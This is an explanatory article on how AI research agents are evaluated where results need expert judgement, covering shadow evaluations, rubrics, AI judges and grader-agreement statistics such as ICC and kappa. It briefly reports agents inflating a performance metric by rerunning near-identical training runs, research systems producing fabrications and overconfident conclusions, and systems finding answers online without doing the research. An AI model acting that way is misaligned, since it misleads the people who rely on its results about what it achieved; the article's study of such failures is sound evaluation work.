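# Evaluating AI Research Agents When the Results Need Expert Judgement

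## What are research agents, and why does grading some of their work need experts?

An AI research agent is a system that carries out the steps of a research project with little human help. Over a long series of actions, it reads the literature, chooses experiments, writes the code for them, analyses the results and writes a paper. It is built around a language model, an AI that produces text and code, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT. The software around the model, called the scaffold, gives it tools such as a web browser and a command line, keeps a memory of earlier work, and supplies standing instructions. Programs can score some of what research agents produce. Other results have no answer key, so evaluators ask people with research experience in the field to judge them.

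Many of the tests concern AI research itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a scheme from the research group Epoch AI to divide that work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing them, and communicating the findings. Agents at OpenAI now do some work in every phase, but high-level planning is still a minimal share of their output. The amount of human help they get also varies. Between January and July 2026, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), citing OpenAI's figures, reports that by November agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

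A mid-2026 project, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), shows the whole process from research question to paper. Machine learning models that make predictions from tables of data become unreliable when new data stop resembling the data they learned from, and an agent was asked to design a detector for that change. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. It had six days, $3,000 of model usage, rented graphics processors and open access to the web.

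The agent's question came from an unpublished human study, a design that Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation. The agent surveyed the literature and drew up hypotheses much like those human researchers had started from on the same question. It tested them one after another, dropped each when an experiment failed, and concluded that the model's internal workings hold no signal that would help a detector. When four rented machines kept crashing, it traced the fault to a missing directory and fixed it. It sent its draft to AI reviewing tools and revised it over ten rounds. When a repeat of the experiment on a second model seemed to overturn the finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. People stepped in only to patch a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable rewrite. Viet Nguyen, one of the human study's authors, graded the agent's paper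 1 out of 6, a strong reject.

Besides the paper, a run like this leaves a log of every message, command and result. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, 2026) points out that a human project usually leaves just a paper, which shows only the path that worked.

An evaluation is any procedure for measuring what an AI system can do. Someone sets a task, runs the system on it and scores the output. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a common scoring rule, so different teams can test different systems and compare the results. RE-Bench, for instance, consists of seven research-engineering problems that agents and human experts work on under time limits.

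An agent's score always reflects both the model and the scaffold. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had agents write follow-ups to scientific papers. In early trials, the agents often stopped before they had a complete submission, so the team added a loop that relaunches the agent up to five times to review and continue its work. Without the loop, the same models would have produced fewer complete papers to grade. Kirgis and colleagues worried that a poor scaffold might explain their agents' failures, so they reran one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Nearly all the same failures recurred.

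### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

A verifiable task is one whose result a program can score against a fixed metric or a known answer. One example is speeding up a training script, the code that teaches a model from data. The agent changes a working script and runs it, and a program measures how long the run took and whether the finished model is as good as before. If the time falls from sixty minutes to fifty at equal quality, the agent has succeeded, and nobody needs to understand the change to grade it. The agent can also try hundreds of variants and keep whatever scores better. Agents have beaten a human baseline at a task of this kind, speeding up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT.

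An open-ended task has no reference answer, and the agent must also decide what would count as a good result. Suppose the new training method works on small models but breaks on large ones, and a researcher wants to know why. The agent has no score to improve, and it must work out which experiment would answer the question before it can run anything. About half of the 15 problems that Lee and colleagues collected are exploratory in this way. In one of these, the agent must map where a theory of plasmas stops predicting what detailed simulations show, and find the first assumption that fails.

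Several decisions in such a project are beyond any scoring program:

- which of the possible explanations deserve a test at all
- what observation would tell one explanation from another
- whether an empty result means that the explanation is wrong or that the experiment was too small or too artificial to show anything
- when to abandon an approach and start over
- when the evidence is sufficient, and how broad a conclusion it will bear

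A program can check that the code ran, that the figures in the paper match the logs, and that the arithmetic of a statistical test is right. It could score the agent's research decisions only if it had a list of the right ones. Nobody has that list while the research question is open, and after it is answered there may be several defensible lists.

The project on tabular data went wrong at these points. The agent tried six statistics of its own design, found nothing, and concluded that there was nothing to find. That conclusion wouldn't follow even if every figure in the paper were correct. Nguyen called the inference "a huge leap". The agent's AI reviewer had raised the same objection, but in a long list with minor complaints, and the agent gave them all about the same weight. Evaluators want experts partly to judge which flaws invalidate a paper.

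### Four ways of grading

An automatic metric is a number that a program computes from the output, such as running time, prediction error or the share of tests passed. Such metrics are inexpensive, repeatable and unaffected by a grader's mood or preferences. They can measure more of research than one might expect. For example, TasteVal, described in *rTaste* (2026), measures how efficiently a model's own experiments reach an expert's score on a fixed task. But a metric covers only what its designers specified in advance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes a case from March 2026 in its research updates, *Notes*, in which software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written code changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Agents can also inflate a metric. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training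 technique to match a recent human paper, and scored them on performance. The agents reran nearly identical training runs so that chance would lift their results, and the researchers had to check every submission by hand. After excluding those gains and accounting for training time, they found that the best agent reached 15% of the human paper's improvement.

For an expert score, a person with research experience in the field reads the output and rates it, usually on a short scale of whole numbers. Kirgis and colleagues used the review form from machine-learning conferences, with an overall mark from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and separate marks out of 4 for quality, clarity, significance and originality. An expert can respond to things that nobody thought to list beforehand, such as an unexpected good idea. Blind peer review also produces expert scores. The developer submits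 an agent's paper to a conference or workshop, and the reviewers grade it without knowing who or what wrote it. In 2025 the developers of the AI Scientist-v2 system submitted three manuscripts to a workshop this way, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. An acceptance alone is hard to interpret, because papers are now easy to generate and a developer could submit dozens and announce only the successes.

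A rubric is a written list of criteria that a grader scores one at a time before combining the scores into a total. *ARE-bench* (Huang, 2026) uses 1,173 yes-or-no items to grade 75 tasks from researchers' ongoing projects. A rubric can also be based on a finished human paper. In *ResearchClawBench* (2026), experts break a paper that the agent never sees into weighted criteria. Lee and colleagues had no finished papers to work from, so they asked scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, what a follow-up to their own work would have to establish. They turned the answers into questions about whether a submission is honest, complete and meets the scientist's standard. These questions are narrower than whether the submission is good science, and much easier to answer. Experts apply their judgement when they write or approve the rubric, so a result they did not foresee may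 receive no credit unless the wording allows for it.

An AI judge is a language model that grades the output of another AI system, often using a rubric. In *FrontierScience* (2026), a set of expert-level science problems, the judge receives the problem, the attempted answer and a rubric worth up to 10 points. It must reason through the rubric item by item, accept the rubric as correct even where it seems wrong, and finish with a total. AI judges are attractive because they are fast. In the study by Lee and colleagues, an AI judge graded 135 submissions in about 63 hours, while Kirgis and colleagues, whose experts needed days for a review, could study only two papers. But this speed is useful only if the judge grades by the same standards as the experts, and *ResearchClawBench* and *rTaste* both cite earlier work that found bias in AI judges and only partial agreement with expert preferences.

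### Why the measurements matter

Much of the interest in research agents comes from the possibility that they will take over AI research, so that each generation of systems speeds up work on the next. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which many years of progress at the current rate would take only months, and notes that AI developers treat the ability to accelerate AI research as a key capability to monitor. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), the report of an expert workshop held by CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, describes automated AI research as a potential source of "major strategic surprise" and judges existing benchmarks insufficient for measuring or forecasting such automation.

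The forecasts depend heavily on the part of research that is hard to automate. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, make this point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If agents do half of the work a hundred times faster than people, the whole project goes only about twice as fast. If they do 90% of it at that speed, the project goes about nine times as fast. A forecaster therefore needs to know how well agents handle the remaining work, and results on verifiable tasks are weak evidence of that.

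A serious counterargument is that AI progress may not need much open-ended research. If most of it can come from improving well-specified metrics, agents that are good at verifiable tasks could contribute a lot. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that this would produce explosive progress, though they expect fast gains in areas such as efficiency. The paper with Kirgis is more guarded and leaves open how much of frontier development depends on open-ended work. The disagreement seems to depend mainly on that question, and a better benchmark score on either kind of task would not answer it.

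Safety decisions depend on the same measurements. OpenAI has committed to slowing or stopping development of systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard, and to keep that commitment it needs to know what its agents can do. Its published success rates cover only tasks for which it could establish a true outcome, so they probably leave out much of the work that calls for judgement. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), such data is also needed to judge whether human review is keeping up with what AI systems produce, and to decide how much to invest in safety research and what governments should require companies to report. The paper adds that current benchmarks mainly test software engineering and largely miss how well agents generate and choose research ideas. Access to a company's internal evidence only partly helps. For METR's *Independent Assessment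 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw confidential material, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what they had found most informative.

In late 2026, agents do very well on verifiable tasks. In Xuan's tests (*REE*, 2026), two agents beat established expert solutions on 86% and 81% of 100 scientific problems. Agents do worse where experts judge the work or set the standard. None of the 135 follow-up papers met all of the scientists' conditions, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a similar gap in METR's latest tests. The gap is uneven, though. Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models produce better study designs than those in a leading political scientist's published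 work, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

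## How do experts score an agent's research?

*Closing the Empirical Loop* notes that no objective test exists for the quality of a scientific manuscript. It describes AI agents that planned and wrote up three studies of human cognition, largely on their own, followed by a structured expert review modelled on peer review. Most expert grading of research agents follows this pattern. An evaluator recruits graders, decides what to show them and whether to reveal the author, gives them a score form, and turns their marks into a result. Each of these choices can change the score for the same research.

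### Choosing graders and what they see

A PhD student in machine learning can usually tell whether an experiment is sound, but may not know that someone published the same result two years ago. A specialist on the exact question would know, but there may be only a few dozen such people, and some will have a favourite method. Lee and colleagues had scientists set their conditions before any agent submitted work, while the authors who graded for Kirgis and colleagues judged the papers only after they were written. Grading afterwards lets an expert reward an idea that nobody foresaw, but also lets the standard shift toward or away from what the agent produced.

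Grading takes the least work when experts see only the finished paper. Conference reviewers mostly work this way. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tells its reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line. This is risky with agents, because an agent can write a polished paper about unsound work. In *Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems*, Gulluoglu, Baby and colleagues (2026) had a system called Kosmos look for signs that a patient with an inflammatory disease will not respond to treatment. After about eight hours, it returned a well-illustrated report with several apparent discoveries. The team found that Kosmos had missed some highly relevant datasets and had treated two nearly identical ones as independent, which only a reader who knew the data would have noticed.

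Grading a report statement by statement doesn't catch what the report leaves out. In an earlier evaluation that Gulluoglu and colleagues cite, independent scientists rated 79.4% of the statements in Kosmos's reports accurate, but that figure doesn't reflect whether a report failed to mention a dataset.

Graders can catch more if they also see the code and data. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compares an AI reviewing tool with an "artifacts-aware" review, which also examines the files behind the paper. It concludes that the tool cannot be trusted on its own, and the artifacts-aware review exposed three kinds of failure. Some faults, however, show up only across many runs. For *The more you automate, the less you see*, researchers ran a system called Agent Laboratory 1,000 times and recorded which benchmarks it chose for its experiments. More than 80% of the choices came from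 the first four listed in its instructions. In a single paper, choosing one of those four would look like an ordinary decision. Logs also take a long time to read. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan report that their team spent over a hundred hours on the logs of the shadow evaluations, far more than most graders could give.

Blinding means hiding from the graders who or what wrote the text. In *The role of large language models in the writing of surgical reviews*, ten AI writing tools and four surgeons in training wrote a short review from the same prompt. The organisers saved each text as a randomly numbered PDF, and the three experienced surgeons who scored them did not know how many were by AI. Style can still reveal the author, so some evaluators test the blinding. The eight urologists in *Confidence without consensus?* guessed whether a person or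 an AI had written each research abstract and rated their confidence in each guess. If graders guess well above chance, their scores may partly reflect their attitude to AI. With blind peer review, the evaluator does not choose the graders, but the standard depends on the venue. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* gives acceptance rates of 70% for the workshop that accepted an AI-written paper and 32% for the main conference.

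### The form and the scale

Besides giving marks, a grader who fills in the conference form that Kirgis and colleagues used summarises the paper, lists its strengths and weaknesses, puts questions to the author and notes which answers would change the score. The grader also rates their own confidence. Each point on the overall scale has a description, which evaluators call an anchor. In shortened form, the anchors are:

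- 6, strong accept: technically flawless work that could reshape one or more areas
- 5, accept: solid work with high impact on a subfield, or moderate-to-high impact on several
- 4, borderline accept: solid work where the case for acceptance is slightly stronger
- 3, borderline reject: solid work where the concerns are slightly stronger
- 2, reject: notable technical flaws, weak evaluation or poor reproducibility
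- 1, strong reject: fundamental problems, such as serious errors or results that are already known

Anchors help graders mean the same thing by a number, as long as each anchor describes a single quality. One item on the urologists' form was whether the abstract was "clearly written and good quality", which makes it hard to score a clearly written abstract of a weak study.

A practice round also helps graders read the anchors the same way. All the graders score the same few outputs separately, compare their marks, and discuss any anchors they read differently. They then score the remaining outputs without conferring, so that their opinions stay independent.

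Graders give whole-number marks on a short scale, but evaluators often treat the scores as continuous. Averaging them assumes that the steps are equal, so that going from 1 to 2 is as large an improvement as going from 4 to 5. The conference anchors give little reason to believe that. Going from 2 to 3 takes a paper from flawed to solid, while 3 and 4 both describe solid work and differ only in a narrow balance of reasons. Graders are also told to use those two borderline marks sparingly. If one grader gives a paper 2 and another gives it 5, the average is 3.5, a borderline verdict that neither of them holds. It is safer to publish the individual marks next to the average.

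Graders also differ in severity. A simple model of a single score is

x = q + s + e

where q is the quality of the output, s is how generous or harsh this grader tends to be, and e is everything else, including the grader's mood that day. When the same people grade every output, s adds the same amount to each output's average and drops out of any comparison between them. The urology study had this design: all eight graders rated all 60 abstracts, for 480 sets of ratings. That is practical with abstracts. Full papers take hours or days each, so evaluators usually divide them among graders, and a paper can then do badly because it went to a harsh one.

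Some graders use the whole scale and others stay near the middle. Suppose one grader gives paper A a 1 and paper B a 6, while a second grader prefers A and gives it a 4 and B a 3. The graders disagree about which paper is better, but A averages 2.5 and B averages 4.5 because the first grader's scores are further apart. An evaluator can correct for this by subtracting each grader's average from their scores and dividing by the spread of those scores. Each grader needs to have scored a fair number of comparable outputs for the correction to work. If someone graded three papers and all three were bad, subtracting the average would hide that.

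A form can ask for separate marks for quality, originality and significance, one overall mark, or both. Separate marks show where a project went wrong. A single combined score could have hidden the gap that Hall and Myers found between designing studies and choosing questions. But someone then has to combine the marks, and a plain average lets originality make up for a fatal error, even though a new and important claim is usually worth little if it rests on a broken experiment. An overall mark lets the expert decide how much each quality matters, but makes the reasons harder to inspect. Separate marks may also not be independent, because a grader who dislikes a paper may mark it down on everything.

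### Absolute scores and pairwise choices

An absolute score rates one output against the anchors. For a pairwise choice, the grader reads two outputs on the same question and picks the better one. Severity then stops mattering, since a harsh grader and a generous one can both prefer A to B, and nobody has to decide what a 3 means. To turn many such choices into a ranking, evaluators can use the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each output a strength. If the strengths of A and B are a and b, the chance that a grader prefers A is

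P(A over B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If experts prefer A to B in three out of four comparisons, the model gives A a score about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3) higher than B's.

Pairwise comparison requires a lot of reading because each comparison means studying two papers. Fifteen papers form 105 possible pairs, though a ranking doesn't need all of them. Comparing agents' papers only with each other also cannot show whether agents produce conference-quality research, since the best of fifteen may still be unpublishable. An evaluator could address this by including human papers of known standing. The two evaluations below both used absolute scores.

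### Agent Laboratory and its volunteer graders

Schmidgall, Su and colleagues (2025) recruited PhD students to grade the output of Agent Laboratory, a system in which several language-model agents take a person's research idea, review the literature, run experiments and write a report. The team gave it five questions, such as whether language models are sensitive to word order in multiple-choice tests. They ran each question with three OpenAI models, producing 15 papers with no human help after the initial idea. Ten volunteers each reviewed three randomly assigned papers, so each paper had about two graders. They rated the experiments, the report and the usefulness of the tool from 1 to 5. Human reviewers also scored the same papers on a NeurIPS-style form, with an overall mark out of 10.

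| Model | Experiments (of 5) | Report (of 5) | Usefulness (of 5) | Overall, conference form (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| o1-mini | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| o1-preview | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.0 |

The usefulness marks are much higher than the rest, probably in part because of how the question was worded. Graders rated how useful an AI assistant would be if it could generate such a report autonomously, so they could rate the assistant highly even if they thought the report was poor. One o1-preview paper, on whether gender affects models' accuracy on maths problems, averaged 3 for its experiments and the maximum of 5 for usefulness. Graders also knew from the question that an AI had written the papers, so the grading was not blind.

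The score differences are weak evidence that some models are better than others. Each model's average comes from about ten ratings, and the overall scores of the best and worst models are half a point apart. If a grader who scores two points lower than the others rated two papers by the same model, that alone would lower the model's average by 0.4. Scores also varied more between papers than between models. On a question about image recognition, GPT-4o's paper averaged 1.5 for its experiments, while o1-mini's averaged 4.0.

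The low overall scores are harder to attribute to harsh reviewing. The 15 papers averaged 3.8, while Schmidgall and colleagues put the average accepted NeurIPS paper at about 5.9. Harshness would explain that gap only if the volunteers as a group scored papers about two points lower than conference reviewers would. An automated reviewer gave the same papers an average of 6.1.

In a second experiment, researchers steered the system at each stage, once on a topic of their own and once on one of the five set questions. They gave the resulting papers an average score of 4.13, and outsiders gave them 4.38, so there is no sign here that people overrate work they helped produce. Researchers scored the papers on their own topics higher (4.25 against 4.0), while outsiders scored the papers on the set questions higher (4.5 against 4.25). The averages for each topic type all fall on quarter points,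 which suggests that only four researchers took part. If so, one grader changing one mark by one point would move an average by a quarter point, which is as large as the gap between topic types in each group.

The outsiders' average for papers written with human help was also 0.58 points higher than the average for papers written without it. Schmidgall and colleagues attribute this to human feedback. They may be right, but the topics were partly different and the groups were small.

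### The shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues used far fewer papers and graders with much more expertise. They worked with the researchers behind two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were not yet public. These researchers wrote a central research question without hinting at promising approaches, helped set budgets large enough to answer it, and later graded the result as if reviewing it for the conference. Giving the agent a question also makes a low score easier to interpret because, as Lee and colleagues note, when an agent picks its own question, a weak paper may come from a poor idea, poor execution or both.

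One question, from the project described earlier, was about detecting when a model for tabular data becomes unreliable. The other was about personas, the stable patterns of behaviour that make a chatbot come across as, for example, formal or cautious. The agent had to find out whether researchers can break a persona into separate traits, and measure and control them, by altering the model's weights (the internal numbers it learns in training). It also had to test whether the traits combine independently, and whether they affect behaviour that the agent had not trained for.

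Both projects used the same model, scaffold and budgets. The agent could check its spending and remaining time at any moment, hand work to sub-agents, and send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. The deadline was originally five days.

In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration and three candidate methods. It tested one, saw some positive results, and settled on it after five hours. It trained models toward five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and compared the changes in their weights. Later it tested a rival method with the same training budget, and the result overturned its main claim. It left almost two thirds of its model budget unspent, and the agent on the tabular project left 59%.

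David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute graded the persona paper, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto the tabular one.

| Criterion | Persona paper | Tabular paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Grader's confidence (of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The two papers have similar averages across the four separate marks, 2.0 and 1.75, but their overall marks differ more. Nguyen's overall mark reflects his judgement that a false inference had invalidated one of the paper's main contributions. Africa complained that the methods looked arbitrary. The agent had hand-picked the traits and measured each one mainly by counting words from a list. A model trained on text typical of a trait will use such words anyway, so the measure may be circular.

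Both graders were impressed by the literature reviews and found the opening hypotheses reasonable. Africa singled out one unexpected result. Training a model on harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, but the agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not. Nguyen commended the tabular paper's honest account of its limitations.

Of the three human interventions, the deadline extension and the rewrite affect how to read the scores. When the agents handed in their drafts, they reported that their own reviewer had given a weak reject, and listed what they would do with more time. The team wanted to see the agents' best work, so it gave them another 24 hours. The authors graded the rewritten papers, so the clarity marks of 1 and 2 came after that help. The third intervention, a fix for a software bug, restarted the agent 14 times in the tabular project and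 five times in the persona project, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since the two papers were about equally weak.

Before the main runs, the team tried both questions with the model's extended reasoning switched off. It did not send those results to the authors because it judged them too poor.

In the repeat of the tabular project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent spent its $3,000 budget in a little over two days. Most of it went on trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. The agent found and used a dataset with a real change in the data, whereas the earlier agent had relied mostly on artificial changes. But its experiments were again too small, and the paper made no new contribution. Kirgis and colleagues report no author's score for this run, so the finding that the same failures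 recurred is the team's own judgement, supported by AI reviews that also rejected the drafts.

The repeat does not settle whether a better scaffold would help. In a *Nature* news story, republished in Chinese by Huxiu as *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), one expert thought that a scaffold with tighter constraints would fix some of the problems. Kapoor's team replied that it was still improving the scaffold and running tests.

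### What the collaborators predicted

Before sharing any results, the team asked twelve collaborators what they expected. The collaborators knew the details of the scaffold, but the survey did not include the research questions. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept, with individual estimates ranging from 10% or less to 95%. Seven said that if the agent failed, weak creativity and judgement would be the cause, and ten expected it to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not. Both expectations fit what the team later saw.

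The collaborators were too pessimistic about the engineering. Nine of the eleven who answered expected the agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve, but it resolved every obstacle except the software bug. Seven expected it to report its results selectively, but the team found no significant cheating of that kind. The agents tended to give up attractive claims when the tests contradicted them.

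The survey gives some protection against hindsight bias, because the team cannot now present the rejections as obvious from the start. It is less useful as a forecast, because the twelve respondents were all working on the study and had little confidence in their answers. Africa was one of them, so he had given a numerical estimate of the agent's chances before he graded its paper.

### Strengths and weaknesses of grading by the original authors

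Nguyen's review shows why Kirgis and colleagues wanted these graders. He found that the detector recommended in the agent's paper was either identical to one published method or a fraction of another, depending on which of two conflicting descriptions was right. He also asked why the agent had rebuilt a competing method when the original code was public. A conference reviewer with a few hours and no background in the question could easily have missed all of this. The human papers were unpublished, so the agent could not have learned their findings in training or looked them up.

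The main weakness is that each paper had only one grader, so the formula above can't separate the paper's quality from the grader's severity. Nguyen's 1 and Africa's 2 could describe equally bad papers if one grader was harsher than the other.

The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. In a side comment that he said he would leave out of a real review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". An agent that answers a question well by another route could lose marks if graders compare its paper with their own. Africa, Nguyen and others who wrote the two human papers also co-wrote the evaluation, and one of them, Stephan Rabanser, belongs to its core team. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively.

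Kirgis and colleagues reply that both papers were unambiguously poor, and the score sheets support them. For the papers to have deserved even a borderline accept, bias would have to have lowered one score by two points and the other by three. The agents' AI reviewer, which had no method of its own to defend, provides some further evidence. It saw only the finished PDF and a review form, and it also objected to the hand-picked traits, the circular measure and the overgeneral conclusion. It was milder, mostly giving a weak reject, so it supports the authors' objections better than their exact marks. It also never accepted anything, so nobody knows whether it would recognise a good paper. Nguyen agreed with the agent where he could, writing that in his own experience the signals it tested indeed do not work.

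The team has published the reviews, survey answers and logs, and invites other experts to judge the papers. At publication in August 2026, these experts could judge only the papers from the persona project. The human paper on tabular data was not yet public, so the team withheld the agent's paper and detailed logs for that project. For later rounds, Kapoor and Narayanan want the core team to include "adversarial collaborators", researchers who expect the opposite result.

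Two papers are also a narrow sample. Both are empirical machine-learning projects aimed at a top conference, and agents might do better on incremental questions that need less creativity. Kirgis and colleagues accept this and plan to test more papers with newer models. They offer shadow evaluations as a complement to automatic scoring and blind review. The design can identify a clear failure. But if a future agent's paper is borderline between a 3 and a 4, one grader who knows an agent wrote it and has a competing paper will not be enough to settle the score.

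### A similar study with published papers

Kirgis and colleagues cite a concurrent study with a similar design, *Real Science Is Harder Than Benchmarks* by Ahmed and colleagues (2026). Five specialised research systems wrote full papers on scientific questions, and domain experts compared each paper with a human original. The topics included machine learning on drug data and agent-based modelling. Gulluoglu and colleagues, from the same research group, report that none of the systems matched the scope or depth of the original studies, and that repeated runs of the same system gave different results. The experts also found severe fabrications, large gaps in the literature coverage and overconfident conclusions.

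The two designs have nearly opposite weaknesses. Ahmed and colleagues' experts had not written the originals, so they had less reason to defend a particular method. But the originals were already published, so a system with web access might find the answer without doing the research. Gulluoglu and colleagues saw something like this when they asked AI systems to read chemical structures from the drawings in scientific papers. The systems often succeeded by recognising a compound's name in the text and looking up its structure online. In the shadow evaluations there was nothing to look up, but the people best able to grade the answer had written the competing paper.

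The repeated runs are another advantage of the study by Ahmed and colleagues. If a system's results vary between runs, part of any score is luck. Kirgis and colleagues had one graded run per question, so readers cannot tell from their scores how much is luck.

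## How is agreement between graders measured?

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different graders give the same outputs the same scores, or put them in the same order. Estimating it requires at least two graders for each output, so the shadow evaluations have no reliability figure. Evaluators can choose among several coefficients, which can give very different results for the same scores.

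### A score as a sum of parts

Most of the theory starts from the model of a single score given earlier, with an overall mean added:

x = μ + q + s + e

Here μ is the mean over all outputs and graders, and quality (q), severity (s) and noise (e) move the score up or down from it. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) applies the same model to medical measurements, with patients in place of outputs.

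Noise includes differences in taste as well as carelessness. If a grader favors elegant theory and gives an extra point to a paper full of it, that point belongs in e, because it reflects neither the paper's general quality nor the grader's general severity. Two careful experts with different ideas of good research can therefore produce a lot of noise.

The variance of a set of numbers measures how widely they spread around their mean. If the parts of the score vary independently, the variance of the scores is the sum V(q) + V(s) + V(e). The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of this sum that comes from real differences between outputs:

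ICC = V(q) / (V(q) + V(s) + V(e))

An ICC of 0.5 means that half of the variation in scores comes from the outputs and half from the graders and noise.

Because V(q) is in the formula, an ICC depends on the outputs as well as on the graders. Suppose V(s) and V(e) add up to 1 for a group of graders. If they grade a mix of excellent and hopeless papers with a V(q) of 4, their ICC is 0.8. If they grade borderline papers just as carefully, but V(q) is 0.25, their ICC is 0.2. A study can therefore raise its ICC by including a few papers that anyone would reject.

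### The same order or the same numbers

The formula above measures absolute agreement, so a grader who is always two points more generous than a colleague lowers it. Consistency leaves severity out:

consistency = V(q) / (V(q) + V(e))

Suppose grader A gives four papers 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and grader B gives them 4, 6, 8 and 10. The papers' average scores are 3, 5, 7 and 9, with a variance of 6.67. The graders' averages are 5 and 7, with a variance of 2. The differences between papers and between graders fully explain the scores, so the noise is zero. Consistency is 6.67 / 6.67 = 1, and absolute agreement is 6.67 / 8.67, or about 0.77.

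Consistency is the right measure when the same people grade everything and the evaluator only wants to know which agent did better. Absolute agreement matters when a score has to meet a fixed threshold, such as a conference's acceptance cutoff, or when different papers go to different graders. Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating both. A clear gap between the two figures is a sign that some graders are harsher than others.

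Consistency requires a little more than the same order. If each of B's scores had been half of A's (1, 2, 3 and 4), the order would be the same and an ordinary correlation would still be 1, but the consistency ICC would fall to 0.8 because B's scores are closer together than A's.

### Close scores with an ICC of zero

Now suppose A gives four papers 5, 6, 6 and 5, and B gives them 5, 5, 6 and 6. The ICC is 0, even though the graders match exactly on two papers and differ by only one point on the other two.

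The papers' averages are 5, 5.5, 6 and 5.5, with a variance of 0.17. Noise would make these averages vary even if the papers were equally good, so the calculation subtracts the variance expected from noise alone. V(e) is 0.33, and averaging two scores halves it to 0.17. Subtracting that from the variance of the averages gives an estimated variance in quality of zero. The scores therefore contain no evidence about which paper is best, though the graders may well be right that all four are middling.

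The same subtraction can produce a negative ICC. If B had given 6, 5, 5 and 6 instead, every paper would average 5.5, so the variance of the averages would be 0. V(e) would be 0.67, the estimate of V(q) would be 0 − 0.33 = −0.33, and the consistency ICC would be −1. A true variance can't be negative, so Liljequist and colleagues treat a negative result as an unlucky estimate, most likely when there are few outputs. A strongly negative value over hundreds of outputs would be harder to explain by chance, and might mean that the graders reward opposite things.

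In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), two experts' scores for 21 outputs differed by an average of only 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, yet the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was −0.15. Either figure alone would mislead a reader, because the average difference shows how close the scores were, while the ICC shows whether the scores distinguished the outputs from one another.

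### Kappa and the problem of items that nearly always pass

Rubric items often have only two possible marks, pass and fail. Raw agreement, the percentage of items on which two graders give the same mark, is easy to understand but includes agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the graders would agree if each kept their own pass rate but assigned passes at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

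Suppose two graders mark 100 rubric items as follows:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 96 | 2 |
| A fails | 1 | 1 |

If graders A and B grade the same 100 items, they might agree on 97 of them, with A passing 98 items and B passing 97. By chance, they would both pass 0.98 × 0.97 = 95.06% of the items and both fail 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.06%. Chance agreement is 95.12%, so kappa is (0.97 − 0.9512) / (1 − 0.9512), or about 0.39. If they had instead both passed 49 items and both failed 48, they would still agree on 97, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.94.

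Real data show the same pattern. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) analyses how two specialists judged whether dogs' eyes were healthy enough for breeding. They agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes (88%), but kappa was 0.18 because almost every dog passed. When the researchers rearranged the data so that about half the dogs passed, with the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

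Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and some prefer measures that avoid it. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that the paradox becomes noticeable once more than about 60% of cases fall in one category, and that Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa, stays close to the raw agreement. Another alternative, prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, is twice the raw agreement minus 1. It gives 0.94 for both versions of the rubric example, so it adds no information to the raw 97%.

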